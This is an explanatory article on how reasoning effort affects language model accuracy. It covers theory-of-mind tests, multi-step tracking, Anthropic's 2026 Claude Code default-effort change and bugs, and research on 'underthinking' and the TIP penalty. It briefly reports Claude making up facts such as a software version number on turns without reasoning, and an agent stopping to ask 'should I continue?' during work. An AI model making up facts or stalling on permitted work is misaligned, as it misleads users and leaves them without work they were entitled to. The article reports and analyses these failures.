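More thinking doesn't always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The hardest of its three question sets, HiToM, has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs inside beliefs, up to four levels deep. A three-level question might be "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carla thinks the keys are?"

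On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest, a large loss of 14.5 points. Effort made almost no difference on the two easier sets. This is the right sort of comparison because it uses one model and the same questions.

The study's other evidence is weaker. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, which Gong and colleagues call a signature of failure. But the long wrong answers came mostly from the questions with the deepest nesting, so difficulty could explain both the length and the errors.

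Part of the drop may also come from an output limit rather than bad reasoning. Where a model allowed it, the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English). If the cap kept a model from giving its answer, the model got no credit. Higher effort would have made this more likely for o3, if the cap applied to it.

Another experiment by Gong and colleagues is consistent with this. They stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. They take this as evidence that long reasoning hurts, but the cutoff may also have produced answers where the model would otherwise never have reached one.

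Some thinking did help on the same questions. Prompting DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, to work step by step raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%. On the four-level questions, Qwen3-32B solved 49 with thinking on that it missed with thinking off, but missed 39 that it solved with thinking off, for a net gain of 10.

Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models did much better on HiToM without the multiple-choice options. From their reading of the traces, the models seemed to be picking the most likely option instead of working out who knew what. A higher effort setting gives a model more tokens for this approach but doesn't correct it.

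### Thirty swaps in a row

*The Deterministic Horizon* examines a different kind of task, where a model must keep exact track of something that changes at every step. In its main test, the model turns one ordering of up to 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. A simple search program can do this in under a tenth of a second.

On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the twelve models got 17% to 42% right by reasoning alone. Encouraging them to reason longer added only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and telling them the minimum number of swaps needed added 3.6 to 6.9 points. With access to the search program, they got 76% to 94% right, and the remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the problem to the program or reading its output.

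Errors add up quickly in a task like this. For GPT-4o, the researchers fitted an upper limit on the chance of getting through m steps without a mistake:

P ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1))

The first term represents a 2% risk of error at each step. The second raises that risk as the reasoning gets longer, to about 5% by step 30. The formula gives 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, close to the measured accuracies of 78% and 34%. The researchers chose its numbers to fit these results, so the match doesn't independently confirm the formula. If the risk stayed at 2%, the formula would give 55% for 30 steps.

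The researchers argue that the transformer architecture itself sets this limit. They put the point where accuracy falls below 50% at 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model. Their evidence that more thinking can't raise that point is weaker, because they ran the reasoning models only at medium effort, and asking a model to think longer tests this less well than raising its effort setting. The small reasoning model o3-mini reached 31 steps, compared with 22 for GPT-4o, a difference the researchers attribute to o3-mini's way of reasoning. The model had also stopped too early in 21% of the failed attempts they analysed, and more thinking might have helped in some of those.

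Still, raising the effort setting could not plausibly match the search program. If an agent has to trace a variable through 40 lines of code, its developer would do better to let it run the code than to raise the effort setting.

### Mending and breaking answers

When a model keeps thinking, it may correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose another round of checking corrects half of a model's wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 20 percentage points and loses 3. If it starts at 95%, it gains 2.5 and loses 4.75, so the same checking lowers its accuracy.

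Tasks gain from more thought when a model can recognise its mistakes. It can run code against tests, substitute a solution back into an equation, or see how a game responds to each move. Mistakes are harder to spot when a task requires keeping exact track of many steps, because a wrong step looks like any other and every later step builds on it. A question about what Ann thinks Ben believes has a definite answer, but the model has no outside way to check it, and a deceptive character gives the model more ways to abandon the right answer and reason its way to a wrong one.

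Extra thought also can't supply missing information. If a contract refers to an appendix that nobody uploaded, the model needs the appendix. Likewise, an agent that has lost its notes needs them back.

### When is a low setting safe?

A low setting is reasonable when the model does well at low effort on similar questions, or when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to spot. This is usually true of rewriting a paragraph or pulling dates out of an email. A low setting is a poor choice for tasks where many conditions must all hold, such as the contract check in the earlier example, unless something else checks the result.

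The signs of too little thought are mostly omissions. The answer may cover only three of the five conditions in the request, treat one case as if it were the only one, or include a claim that something was checked but no result. A reply about ibuprofen that leaves out the question of which blood pressure tablets the person takes would be a bad sign. In agent work, a missing search or untested code can also be a sign. As in the contract example, the length of the answer is weak evidence of whether the model thought enough.

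None of these signs proves under-allocation, since a model can also leave something out because it doesn't know it. Users can again check by running the question several times at both the original setting and a higher one. If the model consistently misses the condition at the original setting but finds it at the higher one, the task needed more thought. If the answers are mixed at both settings, the first reply may have been bad luck.

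Trying every level can be cheap. Simon Willison, a software developer, had the three GPT-5.6 models draw a pelican at all six effort levels, and the cheapest of the 18 pictures cost 0.71 cents. But developers choosing a default need many more trials than one per setting. If the true accuracy is 70% at low effort and 80% at high, a test with 20 questions could easily show no difference or even favour low. A test with 200 questions would usually show the advantage of high effort.

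## What happened when Claude Code lowered its default effort?

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for half an hour or more without supervision. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the tool's default effort from high to medium. It began reversing this five weeks later, and on 23 April it published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

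Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. Some users then reported that it occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the long waits and made subscribers' usage limits last longer.

Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to notice, with a startup message and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. It then restored the old default after users said they would rather start from high and choose less effort for simple tasks.

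Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April, but that day's change covered only Team and Enterprise customers and people using an API key or a cloud provider, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Pro and Max subscribers kept the medium default on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for seven weeks, until 22 April, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*.

Most users stayed on medium, but that doesn't show they preferred it. Some may never have noticed the setting, and some couldn't change it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Pro subscribers couldn't change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

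When Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, Claude Code automatically moved users who had never set an effort level to xhigh, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. A Max subscriber could therefore have gone from high to medium to xhigh between February and April without changing the setting.

### Two other faults at the same time

Two more changes made Claude Code worse that spring, and their dates overlapped with the lower default.

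| Change | Dates | Models affected | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default effort lowered | 4 March to 7 April (22 April for Pro and Max) | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | The model did less work |
| Earlier reasoning deleted by a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | The model lost the reasons for its earlier steps |
| Limit on the length of text | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | The model could write little between steps |

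At lower effort, Claude reasons less and makes fewer tool calls, so it reads fewer files and checks less. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also tends to ask the user for more context instead of working things out itself. At medium effort, Claude might edit a function without checking which other files depend on it. This is under-allocation, and the obvious remedy is a higher setting.

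The bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with each request, so the reasons for each edit stay in the model's context. After an hour without activity, the prompt cache expires and the server has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this processing by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest block of reasoning with every request for the rest of the session.

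Suppose Claude had worked out that a date format had to stay the same because another program reads it. The edit would still be in the conversation, but the reason for it would have been deleted. A few turns later, Claude might tidy up the format and break the other program. Higher effort would help only if the model worked out the reason again, as GPT-6 Astra had to when its software kept only its notes. The deletions also caused repeated cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

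Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 of them open and probably spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

The third change added a line to Claude Code's instructions to the model, meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It did not change the effort setting. Anthropic doesn't explain how the line did harm, but a model builds on the visible notes it writes between steps. The company also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

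Anthropic's engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Checking many lines on many tests will produce a few drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

### What the session logs show

Many of the complaints couldn't have been about the default. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set effort to max and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy", according to Nolan.

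The most widely shared complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Ben Vanik supplied the data and published it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from his logs. The report covers 6,852 session files from four software projects between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

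| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent on lower effort would behave like this, but most of the fall in reading came before Anthropic lowered the default. In Vanik's weekly figures, files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms in these logs as closely matching the three causes in the postmortem, but the other two causes also came after most of the fall.

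Something else must have contributed. One candidate is adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February. Another is the change in Vanik's work, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, across more projects. The early period's percentages also imply a sample of only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the last period.

Some of the report's most dramatic numbers are its least reliable. Vanik's script for catching Claude using phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script may not have existed in the earlier period. The report also estimates that usage would have cost $345 in February and $42,121 in March at standard prices. But its February data includes only 1,498 requests to the model for 5,608 prompts. Each prompt normally needs at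 least one request, so much of that month's data is probably missing.

### What logs can't show about hidden reasoning

Claude Code's logs are a poor record of how much the model thought. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in his own logs and finding a 600-character signature instead of text. The signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, which only Anthropic can decrypt.

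Vanik estimated the length of the reasoning from the length of the signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and readable text, the two lengths correlated at 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March, with the lower default in place, it was about 600, so the estimated length did not drop further when the default changed.

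The estimate depends on signatures having kept the same relation to the reasoning after the text disappeared from the logs in March. A median per block also doesn't give the total, because a model can think in many short blocks between tool calls. And we can't tell from a short block whether the effort setting, the model's own judgement or a software change made it short.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning only changed what users saw and didn't reduce the thinking, but outsiders can't check this. It also doesn't explain the decline in February, when the reasoning was still visible. He pointed to adaptive thinking and the lower default to explain that decline, but only adaptive thinking was introduced early enough to have contributed to it.

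Cherny then used Anthropic's internal records to examine five sessions from another user, all on high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version number, while its answers on turns with deep reasoning were correct. This is better evidence of under-allocation than the logs, although it comes from one dissatisfied user's sessions. That user turned adaptive thinking off and still reported poor results, and the postmortem doesn't mention the problem.

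Some users suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking because it lacked computing power. Vanik's report cites greater variation by time of day as evidence, but the increase depends on two hours with little data. After early March, the median signature length in the best hour was 8.8 times that in the worst, up from 2.6 times before. The best hour had only 13 blocks, and another had only 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again 2.6.

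Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), it also acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Like OpenAI, Anthropic saves money when its subscribers get less thinking, but that doesn't show why it lowered the default effort.

### Were users told?

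Anthropic says it explained the change in a dialog inside Claude Code. According to Cherny, the dialog let users opt out, and Claude Code displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. Anthropic also included the change in the release notes, where it called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the effort level. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* preserves the entry.

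Many users still said nobody had told them. One replied to Cherny that he learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's account of the episode, states that Anthropic didn't communicate the change at all. The release notes show this is wrong, but people often dismiss a dialog without reading it, and few read release notes for a tool that updates several times a week.

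The release notes also didn't mention that Anthropic's tests had found a small loss of intelligence, which was what users most needed to know. Someone who read that medium "works well for most tasks" couldn't tell whether their own work was an exception. Anthropic was still more open than OpenAI had been that winter, when ChatGPT subscribers waited 25 days to learn that their thinking levels had been cut.

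By late April, the argument was as much about Anthropic's replies as about the software. Users told Nolan or wrote online that they felt "gaslit", because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic answered that it had fully documented the technical causes.

### Why the tests missed the damage

The tests showed that lower effort made results worse, but Anthropic misjudged how much this mattered. If the loss was mostly on the hardest tasks, it mostly affected the people most likely to complain. Programmers also find out about mistakes sooner than most ChatGPT users do, because bad code fails. That may be why they objected to giving up accuracy for speed, a trade OpenAI says its own users preferred.

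Anthropic missed the bug for other reasons. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that starts a new session wouldn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, many of whom weren't using the same version as the public. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

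The limit on text passed several weeks of testing because the tests were too narrow. A 3% drop is also easy to miss. If a model solves about 70% of the tasks in a 500-task test, two runs of the same system can differ by two or three percentage points by chance.

The three faults affected different users at different times, so to outsiders they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

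Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions, and to give changes that could make the model less intelligent a longer trial and a gradual release. It didn't promise to ask users before lowering a default again. The company reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

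Claude Code later had more faults like the caching bug. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) counts eight fixes for discarded caches or thinking in a single release that September.

### The default since April

After the reversal, Claude Code defaulted to xhigh effort for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model. That was still the case in July 2026, according to claudefa.st, an independent guide to the program. The newer Opus 5.5, however, is back to a medium default on Anthropic's developer platform. The effort menu in the Claude app now marks each model's default, according to Anthropic's help page.

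Classmethod reports that since September 2026, a Claude Code setting has been able to cap the effort level users can choose, either across all models or for a particular one.

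## Do reasoning models drop good ideas too early?

Underthinking is when a model drops a promising idea too early, and a higher effort setting doesn't necessarily prevent it. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues argued that underthinking is common when reasoning models get hard problems wrong.

They showed clearly that models switch approaches more often in answers that turn out wrong. Showing that the dropped ideas would have worked is much harder, and their evidence for that relies on the judgement of other language models. Later research used puzzles, where software can calculate whether an idea was still workable, and found that models do drop good ideas but often reach the right answer anyway.

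### Cutting a trace into thoughts

Wang and colleagues mainly studied two open models with visible reasoning, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. For most comparisons, they used the problems in the hardest of MATH500's five levels, the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

1. The researchers read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively".
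2. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, searched every response for these expressions and decided whether each one marked a real change or was only a turn of phrase.
3. The researchers cut each response at the real changes and called each piece a thought.
4. Two more language models judged whether each thought could lead to the right answer.

The judges were Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Each judge received the problem, the thought and the correct answer. It was told to check the thought, continue it to the end if it could lead to that answer, and rate its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2. "Correct" here means promising, so a correct thought could still be far from an answer.

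### More switches in wrong answers

On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers used 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and had about 5.2 times as many switches between thoughts. Much of the gap in switches comes from length, since a longer trace has room for more of them. Per token, wrong answers had only about 1.6 times as many switches.

Even that higher rate doesn't show that switching causes mistakes. Harder problems can lead to both more switching and more mistakes, and the models also switched more on the harder levels of MATH500. A model may try one approach after another because it can't find a way to solve the problem.

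Wang and colleagues raised this objection too, and used the judges to answer it. If a wrong answer contains a thought that could have led to the solution, the model wasn't simply lost. According to the judges, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one such thought. In more than half of the wrong answers, over a tenth of the thoughts were of this kind. A notable share of the first few thoughts could also have led to the solution.

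Wang and colleagues' main example is the 7,681-token response from QwQ described earlier. Its first thought was that the problem's two equations looked like those of ellipses. The researchers consider this a valid start that needed more algebra and some optimisation.

### The underthinking score

To measure how much of a wrong answer came after the first good idea, Wang and colleagues defined an underthinking score:

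score = average over wrong answers of (1 − T_first / T_all)

T_all is the number of tokens in the response, and T_first is the number up to the end of the first correct thought. In the ellipse problem, the first thought ended at token 411, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. If the first correct thought had ended at token 6,000, the score would have been 0.22. A wrong answer with no correct thought scores zero, because Wang and colleagues treat it as a lack of understanding.

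A response that switches strategies 24 times scores zero if none of its thoughts was good, while a response that switches once can score above 0.9. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Deepseek R1 and OpenAI o1 suffer from underthinking* therefore misreads the score when it describes it as the frequency of strategy changes.

The table gives the results, with scores multiplied by 100. The last column multiplies each score by the share of answers that were wrong.

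| Test | Model | Accuracy | Underthinking score | Averaged over all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2 | 9 |
| MATH500, hardest level | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4 | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3 | 20 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0 | 35 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0 | 10 |

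On MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than QwQ but has a worse underthinking score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may explore several wrong paths at length when it is uncertain.

Another possible explanation is how the score is calculated. It ignores every question a model got right, so R1's score comes only from problems that were too hard for R1, while QwQ's probably includes some easier ones. The last column avoids this by counting right answers as zero, as Wang and colleagues do later in their paper. On that measure, R1 does better on all three tests. R1's AIME score is also based on only eight wrong answers, so the large gap there could be partly luck.

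### Could the model have finished the idea?

Unlike the model that wrote the trace, the judges had the correct answer, which makes it easier to see which early ideas lead to it and to fill in missing steps. In the ellipse problem, the remaining optimisation may have been the hard part. A judge completing the solution shows that the idea was sound, but not that QwQ could have finished it.

The judges are told not to force an answer when unsure, which reduces this risk a little. A more direct test would return the original model to the point where it switched ideas and make it continue with the one it dropped. *SteadyThought* (2026) does this as part of a training method covered in the next section.

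A model may also fail to recognise a good idea when it has one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how these models work, cites studies in which models discarded correct answers that researchers had given them and went back to reasoning. It also cites evidence that a model's internal activations contain information about whether its answer is right, although the model often fails to use it. In such cases, the model may have had the information it needed to stay with a good idea, so better training might help.

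The judges also made mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested them on the last thought of 90 AIME responses, of which 35 were correct and 55 incorrect. The judges were right about 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they marked 10 of the 55 incorrect thoughts as correct.

That error rate matters because a response can contain many thoughts. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judges approve at least one of n bad thoughts is 1 − 0.82^n, which is 70% for six thoughts and 95% for 15. The finding that over 70% of wrong answers contained a good thought could therefore occur even if the model had no good ideas. QwQ's responses averaged 13 to 21 switching words on the three tests, although some of those words wouldn't mark a real change of thought.

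The underthinking score has the same weakness. Suppose a wrong answer consists of ten equally long thoughts, all of them useless. If each thought has an 18% chance of being misjudged as useful, the answer would score about 52 on average, well within the range in the table.

These calculations probably overstate the problem. A judge that misreads a question may make the same mistake about several thoughts, which would concentrate the errors in fewer responses. The 18% error rate was also measured on final thoughts, which usually contain an answer the judge can check. Abandoned thoughts often stop before reaching an answer, so the error rate for them could be higher or lower. Some of the dropped ideas were surely good, but the judges' ratings aren't reliable enough to tell how many.

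### Counting "alternatively"

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that phrases explicitly abandoning an approach, such as "dead end", "let me try another" and "alternatively", were 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in wrong traces than in right ones. They call explicit abandonment the strongest single predictor of failure among the six habits they measured, which also included hedging and repetition.

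It is unclear how widely the figure applies. The main text applies it to abandonment in general across all the models tested, but an appendix gives the same figure for the word "alternatively" alone, in traces from Nemotron models.

The count is also per trace, so length inflates it. On hard problems, responses from Nemotron's 4-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. A response ten times as long can contain the word "alternatively" far more often, even if the model changes approach at the same rate.

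Lee and colleagues corrected for this by grouping 960 traces by length and counting each habit per 100 words. Abandonment phrases were rare in every group, appearing less than once per 1,250 words. Recalculating numbers the model had already worked out was a much clearer sign of failure. In the shortest group, this happened 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces and 4.9 times in right ones.

The DASH training method provides some evidence that abandoning ideas does harm. Adding it to Dr. GRPO reduced abandonment phrases by 41%, from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, and slightly raised average accuracy. But DASH also reduced hedging and made the model more likely to point out its own contradictions, so the accuracy gain may have come from something other than reduced abandonment.

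### Letting software check the dropped ideas

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which software can calculate whether an idea could still succeed. One is the 24 Game, where the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once.

Suppose a model has to make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6, using each number once. If it starts with 6 × 4 = 24 and gives up because 2 and 3 are left over, it has dropped a good idea, since 24 × (3 − 2) = 24. But it is right to give up if it starts with 6 − 4 = 2, because 2, 2 and 3 can't make 24. The model might write "alternatively" after either attempt, so counting such words can't show whether it was right to switch.

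The researchers also used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, and PlanBench, which includes tasks such as stacking blocks in a required order. A language model translated each step of a trace into a standard form. Ordinary software then tracked the open ideas and calculated whether each could still lead to a solution. With this method, no judge has to guess whether an unfinished idea would work, although the translation can still introduce errors.

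Li and colleagues applied this to 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. Half of the steps with switching words abandoned an idea that could no longer succeed. The same words appeared at only a quarter of the steps where the model dropped a workable idea or an achievable subgoal. This is a serious problem for word counts like Lee and colleagues'. It affects Wang and colleagues less because they also judged the abandoned thoughts, but their method would still miss unannounced changes of approach.

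Models dropped a workable idea at least once in 47% of traces. They typically used a fifth of the trace's tokens on other things before returning to the idea or reaching the end of the trace. The next table shows how this and three related failures were linked to wrong answers.

| Failure | Share of traces | Odds ratio, all problems | Odds ratio, same problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving a workable idea | 47% | 1.07 | 0.83 |
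| Leaving an achievable subgoal for good | 16% | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Rejecting a workable idea for a false reason | 30% | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow | 74% | 2.90 | 4.57 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that a wrong answer is equally likely with or without the failure. The last column compares different attempts at the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the result. In that column, the odds ratios for the three ways of dropping something workable are not clearly different from 1. But the odds of a wrong answer are more than four times as high when an attempt draws an invalid conclusion.

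Li and colleagues conclude that dropping good ideas mostly wastes tokens, because the model usually finds the answer by another route or returns to the abandoned idea. It returned 71% of the time in the 24 Game, 43% in ZebraLogic and 22% in PlanBench. Abandoning a workable idea was associated with more wrong answers only in PlanBench, so it may do more harm on tasks where the model rarely returns.

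Rejecting an idea for a false reason is a different kind of mistake. The model returned to ideas it had wrongly ruled out only 5% of the time. Telling it to be more persistent might not help, because the idea would still seem impossible until the model found the error in its own check.

The study could have missed a real effect on accuracy for several reasons. Four researchers reviewed a sample of the abandonments that the software had flagged and confirmed only 14 of the 44 cases they could decide. Li and colleagues point out that the text of a trace rarely settles whether an idea was still workable. But if many of the flags are wrong, any real link between abandoning ideas and wrong answers would look weaker than it is.

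The comparison also adjusts for trace length, so it could understate the harm of abandoning ideas if some of that harm comes from making traces longer. The table doesn't count traces that ran out of tokens as wrong answers. In a separate analysis of those traces, leaving a workable idea was, if anything, less common than in finished traces of similar length.

In the puzzles, 17.7% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens contained a complete, correct solution, so the model had clearly been able to finish the idea. In the 24 Game, the figure was 31%.

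Researchers disagree about what to call this. Li and colleagues count moving on from a finished solution as underthinking, although we would call it overthinking. For Hu and colleagues, overthinking includes the frequent switching that Wang and colleagues described.

Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same problems. The larger models dropped workable ideas about as often as the smaller ones, though they made fewer of some other mistakes. The comparison covers only one family of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the most capable models of late 2026.

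### Agents and closed models

It is harder to tell whether agents drop workable plans. Li and colleagues left agent work out of their study because such work has no clear definition of an idea that can still succeed. If a coding agent abandons a fix after one failed test, no simple program can calculate whether the fix would have worked. Researchers could restore the project to that point, have the agent continue with the fix several times and count the successes, but this would be slow and expensive for long tasks.

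Hu and colleagues cite research on a different problem, in which agents make increasingly complex plans but don't carry them out. A remedy that makes agents stick to their plans could make this problem worse.

Wang, Lee and Li and their colleagues all tested open models. Wang and colleagues didn't test OpenAI's o1, although The Decoder's headline names it and their paper's original title referred to "o1-like" models. They changed this to "long reasoning models" in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

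OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't count how often a model switches approach, find an idea it abandoned or restart it from the point where it changed course. Summaries are a poor substitute because the model that writes them can leave out dead ends or merge several attempts into one. Running a question many times may show that a model can solve it, but not what went wrong in the runs that failed. The companies have the full traces and could run these tests themselves.

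Hu and colleagues review evidence that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match the computation behind its answer. In some controlled tasks, models reached correct answers after invalid or irrelevant reasoning. A model might therefore drop an idea in its text but still use it in its answer, so even a complete trace can make the switch to another idea look more harmful than it was.

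## Does making a model persist with an idea improve its answers?

If models fail because they drop good ideas too early, preventing early switches should raise accuracy. Since January 2025, researchers have tried this by penalising certain words, interrupting the model or retraining it. These remedies also test whether switching causes wrong answers or only accompanies them. Most of the gains were a few points, and several methods changed other things besides switching.

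### Making "alternatively" less likely

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term underthinking, also proposed a simple remedy, the thought-switching penalty (TIP). Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. TIP lowers the scores of words such as "alternatively" near the start of each thought:

new score = old score − α, for switching words in the first β tokens of a thought

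All other scores stay the same. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each score to get a weight, then divides each weight by the total. Subtracting α from a word's score therefore multiplies its weight by e^−α, which is about 0.05 when α is 3.

Suppose the next word has a 20% chance of being "alternatively". The penalty shrinks its weight from 0.20 to 0.01 and leaves the other words' combined weight at 0.80, so its new probability is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. If the probability had started at 90%, the penalty would lower it only to 31%, so a model that was very likely to switch ideas may still do so.

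Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600 by trying combinations on 60 problems from the 2022 and 2023 AIME. They then tested TIP on other problems, sampling 32 answers to each.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without TIP | Accuracy with TIP | Switching words without TIP | Switching words with TIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
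| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| MATH500, hardest level | QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |

On the AIME, TIP helped stronger models less. This is partly because they had fewer wrong answers to fix, but TIP also fixed a smaller share of them, about 9% of QwQ's wrong answers and 4% of DeepSeek-R1's. With 960 answers per setting, QwQ's 5.8-point gain probably isn't due to chance, but DeepSeek-R1's one-point gain could easily be.

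TIP did not help most where it cut switching words most. On the AIME, it cut QwQ's switching words by only 14%, yet QwQ gained the most. It cut DeepSeek-R1's by 59%, for a gain of one point. If every early switch did similar harm, DeepSeek-R1 should have gained more than QwQ. Perhaps most of DeepSeek-R1's switches were harmless, or it kept changing its approach without using the penalised words.

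TIP seems to have helped QwQ reach solutions it otherwise rarely found. The share of AIME problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 62.7% to 74.0%. For DeepSeek-R1, the share stayed at 89.8%.

Running QwQ four times without TIP and keeping the shortest answer raised its accuracy to 47.0%. This beat a single run with TIP but took about four times the compute. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 50.3%.

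Asking a model to persist worked less well. Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a prompt that included "Try to complete every idea you think of and don't give up halfway". The model's accuracy was 72.4% with the prompt and 73.8% without it, and it still used 12 switching words per answer when prompted. The prompt also asked for brief responses, so the test didn't isolate the effect of asking for persistence.

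### Is it switching or checking?

Words like "wait" often begin a check of earlier work, whereas "alternatively" usually begins a new approach. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) penalised the two groups of words separately. The table shows how accuracy changed on MATH500, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without penalty | Switching words penalised | Checking words penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
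| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8% | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4% | −0.2 | −1.6 |

Penalising switching words made little difference to any of the models. Excessive checking seems to have harmed the two smaller ones more than switching did, which would make their main problem overthinking.

The eight-point gain may be specific to this set-up. Chen and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, which can trap a small model in a loop of repeated checks. *SteadyThought* let the same 1.5-billion-parameter model choose tokens with some randomness and reported 82.0% accuracy on MATH500 without any remedy. A penalty on "wait" may therefore have helped mainly by breaking loops.

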